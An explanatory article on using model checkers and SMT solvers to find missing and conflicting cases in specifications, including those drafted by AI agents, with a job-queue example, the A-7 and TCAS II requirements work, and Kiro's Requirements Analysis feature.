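# Using Model Checking to Find Missing Cases in Specifications Written by AI Agents

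## Specifications, states and what a model checker does

A specification states what a system may and must do, in ordinary or formal language. Engineers build from it and check the finished system against it. It is often a case list, which names situations and the response each requires. It can also be a model in a mathematical notation precise enough for a program to analyse. One way to analyse such a model is model checking, in which a program called a model checker works through the states the model can reach and tests stated properties on them. Designers of hardware and network protocols have used the technique since the 1980s.

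AI agents, meaning language models that work in steps with tools such as a file editor, a shell or a model checker, now draft specifications, including requirements, case lists and formal models. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, the inventor of the coding agent Claude Code, posted that he had used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to model parts of the company's agent software in TLA+, a formal language for describing systems as states and steps. The post drew about a million views, according to *The internet discovers TLA+. Now what?* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2026). Hillel Wayne, who teaches TLA+, welcomed the attention but also worried about it. In *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026), he pointed out that a checker can only verify a property that somebody has thought to state.

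Case lists have the same problem. An agent asked for all the cases that a payment service must handle returns a list of perhaps twenty, each with a sensible response. A reviewer can dispute any of them, but reading the list does not show which cases are missing. A missing case is a situation that can occur but for which the specification has no rule or no state.

### Why reading the list is a weak check

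Language models are worse at producing a full list than at judging single items. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this with a task that needs no knowledge of the world. They gave models fifteen English words and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", and asked for every word that fits. They also asked about each word separately. On a scale where 1 means every right word and no wrong one, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest open model in the main comparison, scored 0.77 when judging words singly and 0.48 when listing them. Three smaller models of the same family wrote the rule as a short Python function, which a computer then applied to the words, and scored about 0.98 or higher. So the models could state the rule but failed to list the matching words correctly.

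The models produced those scores without reasoning first. When the researchers let GPT-5.1 reason before it answered, its listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, nearly closing the gap with its judging score. That improvement seems to depend on having a compact rule to apply to each item in turn. When the task was to write a test suite from a prose description, reasoning narrowed the gap for Claude Opus 4.8 without closing it and did not help GPT-5.1. Drafting requirements looks more like the test-suite task, since the agent isn't given a rule that generates all the cases. Both models now have successors, so these gap sizes are probably out of date.

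A second model is of limited help as a reviewer because models notice missing entries less often than surplus ones. Chen and colleagues planted errors in lists and found that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters caught surplus entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. For GPT-5.1 the ratio was about one and a half. In the earlier *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models both an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 69.6% at naming the removed lines, while three models that looked for inserted lines instead scored 86% or more. Placing a visible marker at each gap raised scores by more than a third on average, which fits the researchers' guess that a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing.

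The closest parallel to specification review comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which model judges read the transcript of a consultation and scored two versions of the clinical note, one of them flawed. Across eight judge designs, the flawed note got the lower score 79 to 94% of the time when something had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time when something had been omitted, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the question did not produce usable detection. Making the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped only partly. The better of two such methods caught 37% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 6%.

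Both remedies replace the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed ones. Model checking does the same for systems that change over time. The agent writes the rules for how the system changes, which language models do comparatively well, and a program generates every situation those rules lead to. The program has only the rules to work from, and a small example shows what it can find with them.

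### One job, two workers

As an example, suppose a queue holds one job, and two programs, workers A and B, can carry it out. The job is queued, running or done, and each worker is idle, working or crashed. A state is one assignment of values to all the variables of a model. The variables here are the job's status and each worker's condition, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Three letters represent each state, one each for the job, A and B, in that order. QII is the starting state, with the job queued and both workers idle. In RWI, the job is running, A is working and B is idle.

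A transition is a step from one state to another, caused by an event and allowed by a rule. The condition under which a rule applies is its guard. Suppose an agent has listed two events, `claim` and `finish`, and filled in a response for each job status:

| Job status | `claim` | `finish` |
|---|---|---|
| queued | If the worker is idle: the job becomes running and the worker working | If the worker is working: the job becomes done and the worker idle |
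| running | Refuse | Same rule |
| done | Refuse | Same rule |

All six pairs of job status and event have an entry, and a reviewer would find little to object to. In TLA+ the rule for `claim` looks like this, with `w` standing for either worker:

```
Claim(w) == /\ job = "queued"
            /\ worker[w] = "idle"
            /\ job' = "running"
            /\ worker' = [worker EXCEPT ![w] = "working"]
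```

The symbol `/\` means "and". A name without a prime mark refers to the present state, so the first two lines are the guard. A name with a prime refers to the next state. A full specification has a formula, usually named `Init`, that describes the permitted start states, and another, `Next`, that joins all the rules with "or". Any event that a guard permits may happen, and the specification does not fix the order of events or assign them probabilities.

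A state is reachable if some sequence of transitions leads to it from the start. Four states are reachable here. From QII, either worker can claim the job, which gives RWI or RIW, and when that worker finishes, the state becomes DII. The other 23 combinations are unreachable under these rules. They include every combination with a crashed worker, because the agent listed no event that crashes a worker.

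The model also needs properties that the checker can test. An invariant is a property that must hold in every reachable state. For example, "at most one worker is working" holds in all four states. Invariants are one kind of safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. Wayne lists another kind, the action property, which compares a state with the one right after it. A liveness property requires that something eventually happens, for example "the job is eventually done".

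### How the checker explores

The most used model checker for TLA+ is TLC. Its inventors, Yu, Manolios and Lamport (1999), in *Model Checking TLA+ Specifications*, describe a search that keeps two records: a set of all the states it has seen, and a queue of those whose next steps it has yet to examine. In outline:

1. Generate every start state, test the invariants on it, and put it in both records.
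2. Take the state at the front of the queue.
3. Compute every state that some rule leads to from there. If there is none, report a deadlock.
4. Test the invariants on each of these states that is new. If one fails, stop and report the error. Otherwise add the state to the set, with a pointer back to the state it came from, and to the end of the queue.
5. Go back to step 2 until the queue is empty.

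This is breadth-first search. It deals with all the states one step from the start before any that lie two steps away, and Helwer (2025), in *Model-Checking Safety Properties*, a tutorial that builds a small checker in Java, likens it to a ripple spreading across a pond. When the search first meets a bad state it has therefore come by a shortest route. Following the pointers back to the start recovers that route, and the result is the counterexample, the sequence of steps that shows how a property fails. (TLC can share the work among several threads, in which case Yu and colleagues no longer guaranteed the shortest one.)

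On the agent's two-event model, the search ends almost at once. TLC reports a deadlock because no rule applies in DII, which the agent may not expect, since the job has finished. An engineer can add a rule that lets a finished job stay finished, or turn off deadlock detection, but turning it off also hides harmful deadlocks.

Harmful deadlocks appear once the model allows workers to fail. Adding the event `crash`, which changes a worker from working to crashed, brings the number of reachable states to six. In the two new states, RCI and RIC, the job is running, the worker that held it has crashed and no rule applies. The other worker is idle but can claim only a queued job. With deadlock detection off, and "at most one worker is working" as the only property, TLC would pass this model. The liveness property catches the fault, as would an invariant requiring that the job is done or some rule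 applies.

The usual repair is a time limit. Add `expire`, by which a running job returns to the queue. It leaves the workers as they are, since the queue cannot tell a crashed worker from a slow one. The dead ends at RCI and RIC disappear, and the number of reachable states jumps to 22:

| Steps from the start | States first met there | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | QII | 1 |
| 1 | RWI, RIW | 2 |
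| 2 | DII, RCI, RIC, QWI, QIW | 5 |
| 3 | QCI, QIC, RWW | 3 |
| 4 | RCW, RWC, DIW, DWI, QWW | 5 |
| 5 | DCI, DIC, RCC, QCW, QWC | 5 |
| 6 | QCC | 1 |

Three steps lead to the state RWW. Worker A claims the job, the time limit expires while A is still working, and B claims the job too. Both are now working on it, so TLC returns those three steps as the counterexample to "at most one worker is working". If both then finish, the job is done twice, which is a minor problem if the job sends an email and a more serious one if it charges a credit card. Nothing in the agent's table was wrong when the agent wrote it. The `finish` rule does not check the job's status, and that was harmless until `expire` made it possible for two workers to hold one job.

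A property that forbids doing the job twice is also awkward to state. After both workers finish, the system is in DII, the same state as after one ordinary run, so no invariant over these three variables can distinguish the two histories. An action property can, by requiring that no worker goes from working to idle once the job is done. The other option is to add a variable that counts finishes, an approach Wayne recommends for properties that depend on more than one step.

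Five of the 27 combinations still cannot be reached. A running job always has a worker that is working or crashed, which excludes RII. A finished job always has at least one idle worker, because the worker that finishes the job becomes idle and no worker can claim that job again. That excludes DWW, DWC, DCW and DCC. Nobody needs to write rules for these five, although a reviewer who has only the list of 27 might well ask for them.

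### Properties that pass too easily

`expire` does not fix every stuck job. In QCC, the job is back in the queue, but both workers have crashed and no listed event can repair either of them, so the liveness property "The job is eventually done" fails. TLC could not check liveness when Yu and colleagues described it, but it can now. It searches for a run that continues forever without the required event, either by repeating a loop of states or by staying in one state.

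Liveness also needs a fairness assumption, because a TLA+ model allows the system to do nothing. Without one, even the two-event version has a run in which neither worker ever claims the job. Weak fairness means that an event that stays possible must eventually happen, and the two-event model passes when this is assumed for `claim` and `finish`. QCC fails under any fairness assumption because no event is possible there. An agent that omits the assumption gets an uninteresting counterexample and may drop the property in response. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) lists a missing fairness condition among the small mistakes that let a specification compile while it describes the wrong behaviour.

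Safety properties have the opposite weakness, since a system that does nothing satisfies them all. Mészáros and colleagues demonstrate this with a model in which three computers elect a leader. TLC finds 38 reachable states and confirms that there are never two leaders. When they change one rule so that a computer can vote twice, TLC returns a six-step run that ends with two leaders. They then introduce a typo that stops anything from happening, and the check for two leaders passes again.

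A simple defence is to assert that something which should be possible never happens, and see whether the checker refutes it. TLA+ properties have to hold of every run, so an author can't directly state that some run finishes the job. But the author can state "the job is never done" as an invariant, and if the model allows the job to finish, TLC reports a counterexample with the two steps `claim` and `finish`. Helwer uses this method to solve the puzzle of measuring out four gallons with a three-gallon and a five-gallon jug. The invariant is that no jug ever holds four gallons, and the counterexample is the solution. The same method shows whether each case in a list drafted by an agent can arise.

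### Searching with a solver instead

TLC visits states one by one, so it needs a finite model, and the author has to choose its size, such as one job and two workers. If TLC finds no errors, that result covers only the chosen size. The number of states grows steeply with size, from 38 in the leader election with three computers to more than a million with nine.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once and, if they can, returns values that satisfy them. To use one for model checking, a tool makes a separate copy of the variables for each moment in a run. For a three-step run of the job queue, the conditions are that the copy at moment 0 is a start state, that some rule connects each copy to the next, and that both workers are working at moment 3. The solver finds values that satisfy these conditions, and they describe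 a run with a `claim` by one worker, then `expire`, then a `claim` by the other. The corresponding conditions for runs of one or two steps have no solution. Apalache, another checker for TLA+, works in roughly this way.

A solver can treat a time limit or an account balance as a number, without trying each value in turn. However, a result for runs of three steps doesn't establish what happens in runs of ten. A solver can also examine a single state without considering how the system reached it. The formal test for a missing rule works this way, so it can return a state, such as RII, that the system never enters.

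Model checkers can have bugs too. Konnov (2026), in *Who checks the model checkers?*, describes a project that automatically generates TLA+ specifications, runs them through both TLC and Apalache, and compares the verdicts. In early 2026 he and others were still finding bugs in both tools, which he calls far from trivial. Many new alternatives to TLC have appeared since then. Konnov worries that AI wrote much of their code, so a user of a newer tool has some reason to run the same model through an older one as well.

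### Complete relative to what

The agent's table for the job queue had every cell filled in but left out crashes. Whether it was complete therefore depends on what we compare it with, and there are at least six options.

- Relative to the situations it names, a specification is complete when every listed status has a response to every listed event, as in the agent's table.
- Relative to the states the design can reach, it is complete when each of them either has a rule that applies or is a proper place to stop, and QCC is neither.
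- Relative to a source document, it is complete when everything the document requires has a counterpart in the model, so a sentence about cancelling jobs would expose a gap in this one.
- Relative to the running system, it is complete when the model contains the states and steps of the actual code, unlike the specification of the etcd database that Claude wrote for the team behind SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, which ran in TLC but reproduced a published protocol instead of etcd's own version of it.
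- Relative to the properties that matter, it is complete when the stated properties would reject any behaviour its owners would call wrong, and Wayne complained in March 2026, in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, that AI-written specifications mostly check obvious ones.
- Relative to the real world, it is complete when its assumptions about its surroundings are true and it leaves out nothing there that could upset the system, such as a power cut that stops both workers and wipes the queue.

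## Whether every listed situation has a rule

In the narrowest of these senses, a specification is complete if every situation it names has a rule. A program can check this from the text of the rules alone, without following any sequence of steps, so this check usually takes the least computation.

Take one event and the rules for responding to it, with guards g1 to gn. Let D be the domain constraint, a formula that collects the known facts about the variables, such as their types, their ranges and any fixed relations between them. The rules are complete when no assignment of values satisfies

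```
D ∧ ¬(g1 ∨ g2 ∨ … ∨ gn)
```

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", so the formula describes a situation that D permits and in which every guard is false. If an SMT solver finds values that satisfy it, those values are a missing case. The rules are consistent when, for every two guards gi and gj that lead to different outcomes, no assignment satisfies

```
D ∧ gi ∧ gj
```

A solution to this formula is an overlap, a situation in which two rules apply and call for different things.

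### A table with one gap and one overlap

Suppose an attempt at a job has just failed and the queue must select the next action. The variable `attempts` counts the tries so far, and `age` is the number of minutes since the first try. D restricts `attempts` to whole numbers from 1 to 5 and `age` to values of at least 0.

| Rule | Guard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `attempts` < 3 and `age` ≤ 60 | Try again |
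| 2 | `attempts` > 3 | Abandon the job |
| 3 | `age` > 60 | Alert a person |

A gap exists where all three guards are false. Guard 2 is false when `attempts` is at most 3, and guard 3 is false when `age` is at most 60. When `age` is that low, guard 1 is false only if `attempts` is at least 3. The gap therefore occurs when `attempts` is exactly 3 and `age` is at most 60, which is a third failure within the first hour. Changing > to ≥ in rule 2 closes this gap.

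Three pairs of guards need to be tested for overlap. Guards 1 and 2 contradict each other on `attempts`, and guards 1 and 3 on `age`. Guards 2 and 3 can both hold, for example after a fourth failure at 61 minutes, when the queue should apparently both abandon the job and alert someone. The solver can find this overlap, but someone who knows what the queue is for has to decide which outcome is right.

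The result also depends on D. Suppose the queue always waits at least 45 minutes between tries. Then a third failure can't come before minute 90, and adding this to D removes the gap because the situation can't arise. But if an operator can press a button to retry immediately, the assumption is false, and including it in D hides a real gap.

An author can also make any table complete by adding a last row that reads "otherwise, alert a person". This may be a sensible default, but the completeness test will then pass no matter which situations the author forgot.

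### The A-7 experiments

Much of the evidence that people leave such gaps comes from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In the late 1970s, the requirements for the flight program of the A-7, a Navy attack aircraft, were written as tables, using a new method that became known as Software Cost Reduction (SCR). One type of table, the condition table, defines an output. Each row covers one or more modes, which are broad operating situations, and each cell gives the condition under which the output takes the value at the top of that column.

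*Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, 1996) describes a program that checks these tables. It applies the two tests above to each row, under the names Coverage (the conditions leave no possibility out) and Disjointness (no two conditions can hold at once). One of the paper's examples is a system that injects coolant into a nuclear reactor. When water pressure is too low, injection is off if the operator has overridden it and on if not. If the table's author drops the "not", both cells contain the same condition and the row fails both tests. The table then gives no value for injection when pressure is low and there is no override.

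The researchers ran the program on a revised version of the A-7 requirements, which describe a flight program of more than 16,000 lines of assembly code. In the first experiment it checked all 36 condition tables, 98 rows in total, and reported 19 errors. Seventeen of them, spread over 11 tables, were real, and all 17 were missing cases:

| What the tables left out | Instances |
|---|---|
| One of the three values of a variable for slewing (re-aiming a device) | 9 |
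| Some submodes of a mode called GRTest | 4 |
| A steering phase, after a revision had gone from three phases to four | 3 |
| Part of the range of possible conditions in one other row | 1 |

These are ordinary oversights. *Consistency Checks for SCR-Style Requirements Specifications* (Heitmeyer and Labaw, 1993), an earlier report on the work, attributes the nine slewing errors to tables that gave the behaviour before and after slewing but not during it. The steering errors show how a complete list can become incomplete when somebody adds a value elsewhere in the document.

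The second experiment covered the three tables that define how the aircraft's software moves between modes. They have 48 modes and 700 rows, and the program found 57 overlaps, 54 of them in the weapons table. In one of the other three overlaps, the same event during inertial navigation could send the system into either of two new modes. Heitmeyer and colleagues thought a few of the 57 were probably harmless because the events behind them may be impossible. Many of the weapons overlaps were already in the prose documents that the tables were partly based on.

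The second experiment found no missing cases, but the program did not look for any. In SCR, an event that a mode table does not list leaves the mode unchanged, so these tables are complete by definition, like a table that ends in "otherwise". If the A-7 engineers forgot an event that should have changed the mode, this check could not have found the omission.

All the checks together took 245 seconds on a workstation of the time. Two teams had carefully reviewed the document before publication, one of computer scientists from the laboratory, including Labaw, and one of the engineers who maintained the flight program. Heitmeyer and colleagues convincingly explain why both teams missed the gaps in the condition tables. A reviewer can see an overlap by comparing two cells, but to see a gap they must know every value a variable can take. The A-7 document listed those values on another page or,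 in several cases, not at all. The checking program also requires the list of values, so authors who use it have to write the list down.

The researchers were testing their own tool on a single document, and nobody knows how many other errors remained in it. Still, 17 confirmed gaps in 98 rows is a lot after two expert reviews. *Tools for constructing requirements specifications* (Heitmeyer, Archer and colleagues, 2005) reports that later, in 1998, software tools also exposed 28 errors of various kinds in the requirements for a commercial flight guidance system. The project leader had said that the document "represented our best effort at producing a correct specification manually."

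### The collision-avoidance requirements

The two false reports among the 19 on the A-7 were easy to dismiss. They concerned three values that describe the combined settings of two input devices, and the researchers confirmed by hand that the rows were correct. False alarms became a much larger problem with TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System that US rules require on larger airliners. The system tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision threatens. Its requirements fill about 400 pages in the Requirements State Machine Language (RSML). Each transition in RSML has a trigger event and a guard. The guard is a table whose rows are conditions and whose columns are the combinations of those conditions that make the guard true.

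In the mid-1990s Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson built a tool that takes the transitions leaving a state on the same trigger and applies the two tests to their guards. It combines these local results into conclusions about the whole specification, so it never has to explore the states. They ran it on large parts of the TCAS II requirements, and Heitmeyer and colleagues report that it found errors that an extensive manual review had missed. One concerned the sensitivity level, which sets how much airspace around the aircraft the system protects. According to a University of Washington slide, *Deterministic transitions*, an early version allowed the system to go from level 4 to either level 2 or level 5 under identical conditions.

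### Gaps and overlaps that cannot occur

In *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements* (1998), Barbara Czerny and Heimdahl traced the tool's false alarms to information that the analysis leaves out. The fast version of the analysis stores guards as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), compact graphs of true-or-false formulas. It treats every condition as a separate yes-or-no variable and ignores any arithmetic inside it.

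Suppose one rule applies when x − y > 1200 and another when x ≤ 1200 + y. The second inequality is the first one negated and rearranged, so exactly one of them is true for any two numbers. A tool that cannot interpret the arithmetic treats them as two unrelated yes-or-no variables, which have four combinations. It reports an overlap where both are true, which is the example Czerny and Heimdahl use. For the same reason, it would report a gap where both are false, although no values of x and y produce that combination.

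Other false alarms need more reasoning to dismiss. For example, a report may require i > j, j > k and i − k < 0. Any two of these conditions can hold together, but not all three. Czerny and Heimdahl used a theorem prover called PVS to remove such reports. A modern SMT solver does this automatically for arithmetic that doesn't multiply variables together, but products and quotients of variables are harder. No solver can remove a false alarm when ruling it out depends on a fact missing from the model, such as how the environment behaves or how one part of the system constrains another.

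The BDD analysis returned over four million potential overlaps for two transitions that change how TCAS II classifies a nearby aircraft. Czerny and Heimdahl looked for missing information and found one such fact, a link between two items in the specification. Whenever the input Other-Alt-Reporting is true, the system component Alt-Reporting must be in its state Yes. After they added this fact and switched on some simple reasoning about conditions, all the overlaps disappeared. PVS had run for more than a day on the same two guards before they stopped it, but with the added fact it proved the guards consistent in 45 seconds.

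The researchers then analysed fourteen more pairs of guards, and nine still had overlaps after the PVS analysis, between one and 46 per pair. The overlaps seemed real when inspected by hand. The researchers sent them to the specification's maintainers, who explained that in their reading of RSML a transition out of a higher-level state takes precedence over one out of a lower-level state. The two transitions could therefore never conflict, so these overlaps were all false too. The researchers had analysed the rules correctly, both with the tool and by hand, but they didn't know this convention for reading them.

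When a report is too long to read, Czerny and Heimdahl assume that most of it is spurious, because the people who wrote the specification meant it to be consistent and probably came close. That assumption is reasonable for a mature aviation document but riskier for a first draft, whether a person or an agent wrote it. A fact added to D to suppress the tool's warnings deserves as much scrutiny as any of the rules.

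### Model checking the same requirements

The other way to deal with false alarms is to find out which states the system can enter. A team at the University of Washington did this for part of TCAS II with SMV, a model checker that uses BDDs to handle sets of states together instead of one at a time. Anderson, Beame and colleagues first described the work in *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1996), and Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) gave a fuller account in a journal article of the same title.

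The team translated the part of the requirements that describes the pilot's own aircraft, about 30% of the document. They replaced most of the part that tracks other aircraft with variables that could change almost freely. The resulting model had about 10<sup>65</sup> states, of which at least 10<sup>56</sup> were reachable. The first successful search for overlaps ran overnight. After the team found a better way to represent numbers, it took about six and a half minutes. The search found the overlaps that Heimdahl and Leveson had already identified in an early version, and found none of them in a later version.

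Chan and colleagues explain why analyzing the tables alone is less accurate than model checking. Table analysis can report a conflict in a state that the system never enters, leaving the user to check whether the state is reachable, whereas a model checker returns a run that leads there. It considers only transitions with the same trigger, so it misses conflicts between transitions whose different triggers arrive together. It also treats conditions such as "altitude above 10,050" and "altitude below 1,950" as unrelated, while the SMV model stored the altitude itself as 15 binary digits, which ruled out both conditions being true at once. The team compared the two methods only on overlaps. They say SMV could check for missing rules in the same way, but report no such check.

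Model checking takes more effort than checking tables, and it too raises false alarms. One function in the requirements, Displayed-Model-Goal, sets the rate of climb or descent shown to the pilot. Its eight cases are supposed to exclude one another, but SMV found a run in which two of them applied. In that run, the advice about another aircraft jumped from a stronger climb to a stronger descent in one step, which the full specification forbids but the simplified model allowed. After the team ruled out that jump, SMV found no more overlaps. Chan and colleagues argue that such work is worthwhile because it shows how one part of a specification depends on another, which large documents often leave unstated. They regard the two methods as complementary. Heitmeyer and colleagues likewise recommend the easier table checks early and model checking later.

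The same function shows that a complete and consistent table can still contain a wrong rule. Its eighth case is "otherwise", so every situation has a rule, and after the correction no situation had two. The team then checked whether the displayed rate always agrees with the advice the pilot receives at the same moment. SMV found a run in which it does not. TCAS II advises a descent, then a faster descent, and then, as the situation changes, a climb. At that point only the seventh case applies, and it wrongly sets the displayed goal to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. As far as the team knew, nobody had noticed this error before.

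### The job queue passes

The agent's first list for the job queue passes both tests. `claim` and `finish` each have three guards: the job is queued, the job is running, and the job is done. D restricts the job to one of these statuses, so the completeness formula has no solution and no two guards can hold at once.

A stricter test includes the workers, because the rule for claiming a queued job applies only to an idle worker and the rule for finishing a job applies only to a working one. The solver then finds two gaps: a working worker claiming a queued job, and an idle worker finishing a job. Both are false alarms under the agent's two events, because nobody is working while the job is queued and an idle worker has nothing to finish. With those facts in D, the list passes again. But if somebody adds `expire`, which returns a job to the queue while its worker may still be busy, the first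 fact is no longer true, and keeping the old D would hide a case that can occur.

Neither version of the test produces a worker crash, because the solver can only combine variables and events that the author has declared. If the agent had declared "crashed" as a worker mode, a different SCR check might have helped. That check requires every declared mode to be reachable from the starting mode through some chain of transitions, and no transition in this list leads to "crashed". Since the list includes neither the mode nor the event, someone who knows that workers crash has to add them.

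## Finding gaps in requirements that an agent drafts

Engineers wrote the A-7 and TCAS II requirements in tables that a program could read, but an agent usually drafts requirements as sentences. Before a solver can look for gaps, somebody has to turn those sentences into formulas and declare the variables and events they use. In May 2026 Amazon added a feature called Requirements Analysis to its coding tool, Kiro, that uses a language model to do this.

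### What models do with an incomplete request

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write code when nobody fixes the gaps in a task description. GPT-4 wrote an incomplete, an ambiguous and a contradictory version of each task description in two standard benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Five researchers reviewed these versions, and the team corrected any that seemed unnatural or lacked the intended flaw. Seven models then wrote code from each version, and the team scored it with the benchmarks' original tests. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval tasks that three of the models solved.

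| Model | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.8 | 45.1 | 34.8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.0 | 61.1 | 56.1 | 8.5 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 50.0 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 4.9 |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. One MBPP task asks for the n smallest items in a dataset, and its contradictory version adds that the function should return only one item. Code that follows this addition fails the original tests. The incomplete version asks only for "items from a dataset", which isn't enough for any programmer to know which items to return. The scores therefore partly measure how much information the descriptions lost, which makes them weaker evidence of how well the models handled the flawed descriptions.

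More worryingly, the models still wrote code that ran. With incomplete HumanEval descriptions, 98% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error, but fewer than half were correct, so a user would see no sign of trouble. The models were also poor at spotting flawed descriptions when asked to. The best score for telling clear descriptions from unclear ones was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All seven models are several generations old, and current ones probably do better.

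Models sometimes fill in an unstated requirement on their own, at a rate of 41.1% in *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). But the paper also found that prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Writing down every requirement did not reliably help, partly because requirements can conflict.

### Rewriting the requirements

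Kiro turns a user's request into requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks and finally code. Requirements Analysis, which launched on May 12 according to SiliconANGLE (2026), is an optional step before the design. A language model rewrites vague requirements and translates them into logic, then an SMT solver searches that logic for conflicts and gaps.

Kiro's launch post, *Requirements analysis*, justifies the feature partly by citing Larbi and colleagues' figure that 60–90% of the valid code written from unclear prompts is wrong. The figure comes from their summary, but on HumanEval only contradictory descriptions gave rates in that range for all seven models. With incomplete descriptions, 31–60% of the programs ran but gave wrong results, depending on the model.

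Kiro writes its requirements in EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, which uses a few fixed sentence patterns. WHEN introduces an event, WHILE introduces a state, and IF introduces an error condition. The rest of the sentence states what the system "shall" do. The launch post follows one example, a feature that lets a property owner delete a property from a rental platform. The first draft had five criteria, including one that required the system to remove the record and another that required it to keep the record for audit.

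To refine such a draft, the model lists the conditions that must hold for a deletion to succeed, identifies what could prevent each one, and checks whether a criterion already covers that failure. In the example, it resolved the contradiction by hiding the record from users and keeping it for auditors. It also added criteria for a property with active leases, a property that does not exist, and an owner who cancels at the confirmation prompt.

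All three additions came from the language model, before the solver ran. This stage can therefore supply cases that the completeness test on the job queue could not. For example, a language model listing what could stop a job from being done may well include a crashed worker. But it can still leave prerequisites off the list.

The refined list has its own problems. One criterion requires the platform to mark a property as deleted when the owner confirms, and another requires it to reject the deletion if the property has active leases. Read literally, both apply when an owner confirms the deletion of a leased property. It is also unclear whether the rule for a property that does not exist applies to a second attempt to delete the same property, since the record still exists for auditors but not for the owner. Kiro's engineers acknowledge that refinement cannot guarantee a consistent or complete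 list, so they follow it with logical analysis.

### Translating each sentence several times

In the second stage, the model writes a formal version of the requirements in the input language of SMT solvers. A schema declares the events, states, inputs and outputs, and each criterion has one formula. Background assertions state facts that are implicit in the requirements, such as that a duration can't be negative. These assertions serve as the domain constraint D in the completeness test.

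A language model may translate the same sentence differently each time, and the tool uses this to look for ambiguity. It collects several translations of each criterion and has the solver group those that mean the same. Two formulas F and G are equivalent if no assignment of values satisfies

```
(F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬F ∧ G)
```

If some assignment does satisfy it, the two translations differ in that situation. Suppose one translation of "the duration is positive" is duration > 0 and another is duration ≥ 0. The solver returns duration = 0, and a model can turn this into a question for the user about whether a duration of zero counts. Two translations that differ only in the order of their conditions go in the same group and don't lead to a question.

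The tool then measures how widely the translations are spread over the groups, a quantity known as semantic entropy. If p1 to pn are the shares of translations in each group, the standard formula is

```
H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + … + pn log2 pn)
```

If ten translations all agree, H is 0. If six translate "remove the record" as permanent deletion and four as hiding it, H is about 0.97. If all ten differ, H is about 3.32. Kiro sets two thresholds for H. Below the lower one, it accepts the majority translation. Above the higher one, it discards the translations, and the sentence needs rewording. Between the two, it finds a situation in which the two most common translations differ and asks the user which translation is right. With thresholds of 0.5 and 2, for example, the six-to-four split would lead to a question.

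This method finds sentences that the model translates in several ways, but people may not find the same sentences ambiguous. In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research describes a user who asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list of numbers. Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the function could keep one copy of the 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or drop both copies and return 1, 3, 4. Lahiri notes that a typical model keeps one copy. If all ten translations do so, the entropy is zero, and a user who wanted the other result never gets a question.

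### Five rules for an order

In the third stage, the solver examines all the formulas together. The launch post illustrates this with five rules for an order system. In the formulas below, → means "if … then", and `closed` means that the system has already cancelled and refunded the order.

| Rule | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Fulfil a submitted order if stock is available | submitted ∧ available → fulfilled |
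| R2 | Put a submitted order on backorder if it is not | submitted ∧ ¬available → backordered |
| R3 | Never put an order on backorder | ¬backordered |
| R4 | Refund an order when the customer cancels it | canceled → refunded |
| R5 | Do not fulfil a cancelled and refunded order | closed → ¬fulfilled |

R2 and R3 conflict, but the solver would miss this if it checked only whether all five rules can be true together. All five are true when nobody submits an order, because an "if … then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. The tool therefore also requires R2's guard to be true. With `submitted` true and `available` false, R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids one, so no assignment satisfies all the rules. The solver also returns R2 and R3 as the smallest set of rules that conflict. The two could hold together only if customers never ordered anything that was out of stock, which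 the order system cannot control.

The next conflict depends on more rules. Suppose a customer resubmits an order that the system has already cancelled and refunded, so `submitted` and `closed` are both true. The solver considers the two possibilities for stock separately:

- If stock is available, R1 requires the system to fulfil the order and R5 forbids it.
- If stock is not available, R2 requires a backorder and R3 forbids it.

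The system has no permitted response in either case. The second case only repeats the earlier conflict and doesn't involve R5. If the team deletes R3, the system can put the resubmitted order on backorder, leaving only the conflict between R1 and R5. That conflict is a defect only if a customer can resubmit an old order. If trying again creates a new order with its own record, a closed order never receives `submitted`, so the conflict can't occur.

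A set of rules can also permit something absurd even when it has no conflicts or gaps. These five rules allow the system to ship an order at the moment the customer cancels it. R4 requires a refund, but R5 does not forbid shipping until the order is in the cancelled and refunded state. To catch such cases, the tool generates examples of behaviour that the rules allow or forbid and asks the user to confirm them. There are far too many examples to show, so a language model picks the ones that seem surprising given the feature's purpose.

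### Whether a situation without a rule is a defect

The tool's last finding on the order system is a gap. It looks for a situation in which the guards of R1, R2, R4 and R5 are all false. It has to leave out R3, which always applies and would make any set of rules look complete. Between them, R1 and R2 cover every submitted order, so the gap is

```
¬submitted ∧ ¬canceled ∧ ¬closed
```

This describes an order that nobody is submitting or cancelling and that the system has not closed. For most orders this is a harmless idle state, though the launch post treats it as a missing rule. The completeness test in the previous section, which takes one event at a time, would find no gap here because R1 and R2 cover every submission and R4 covers every cancellation.

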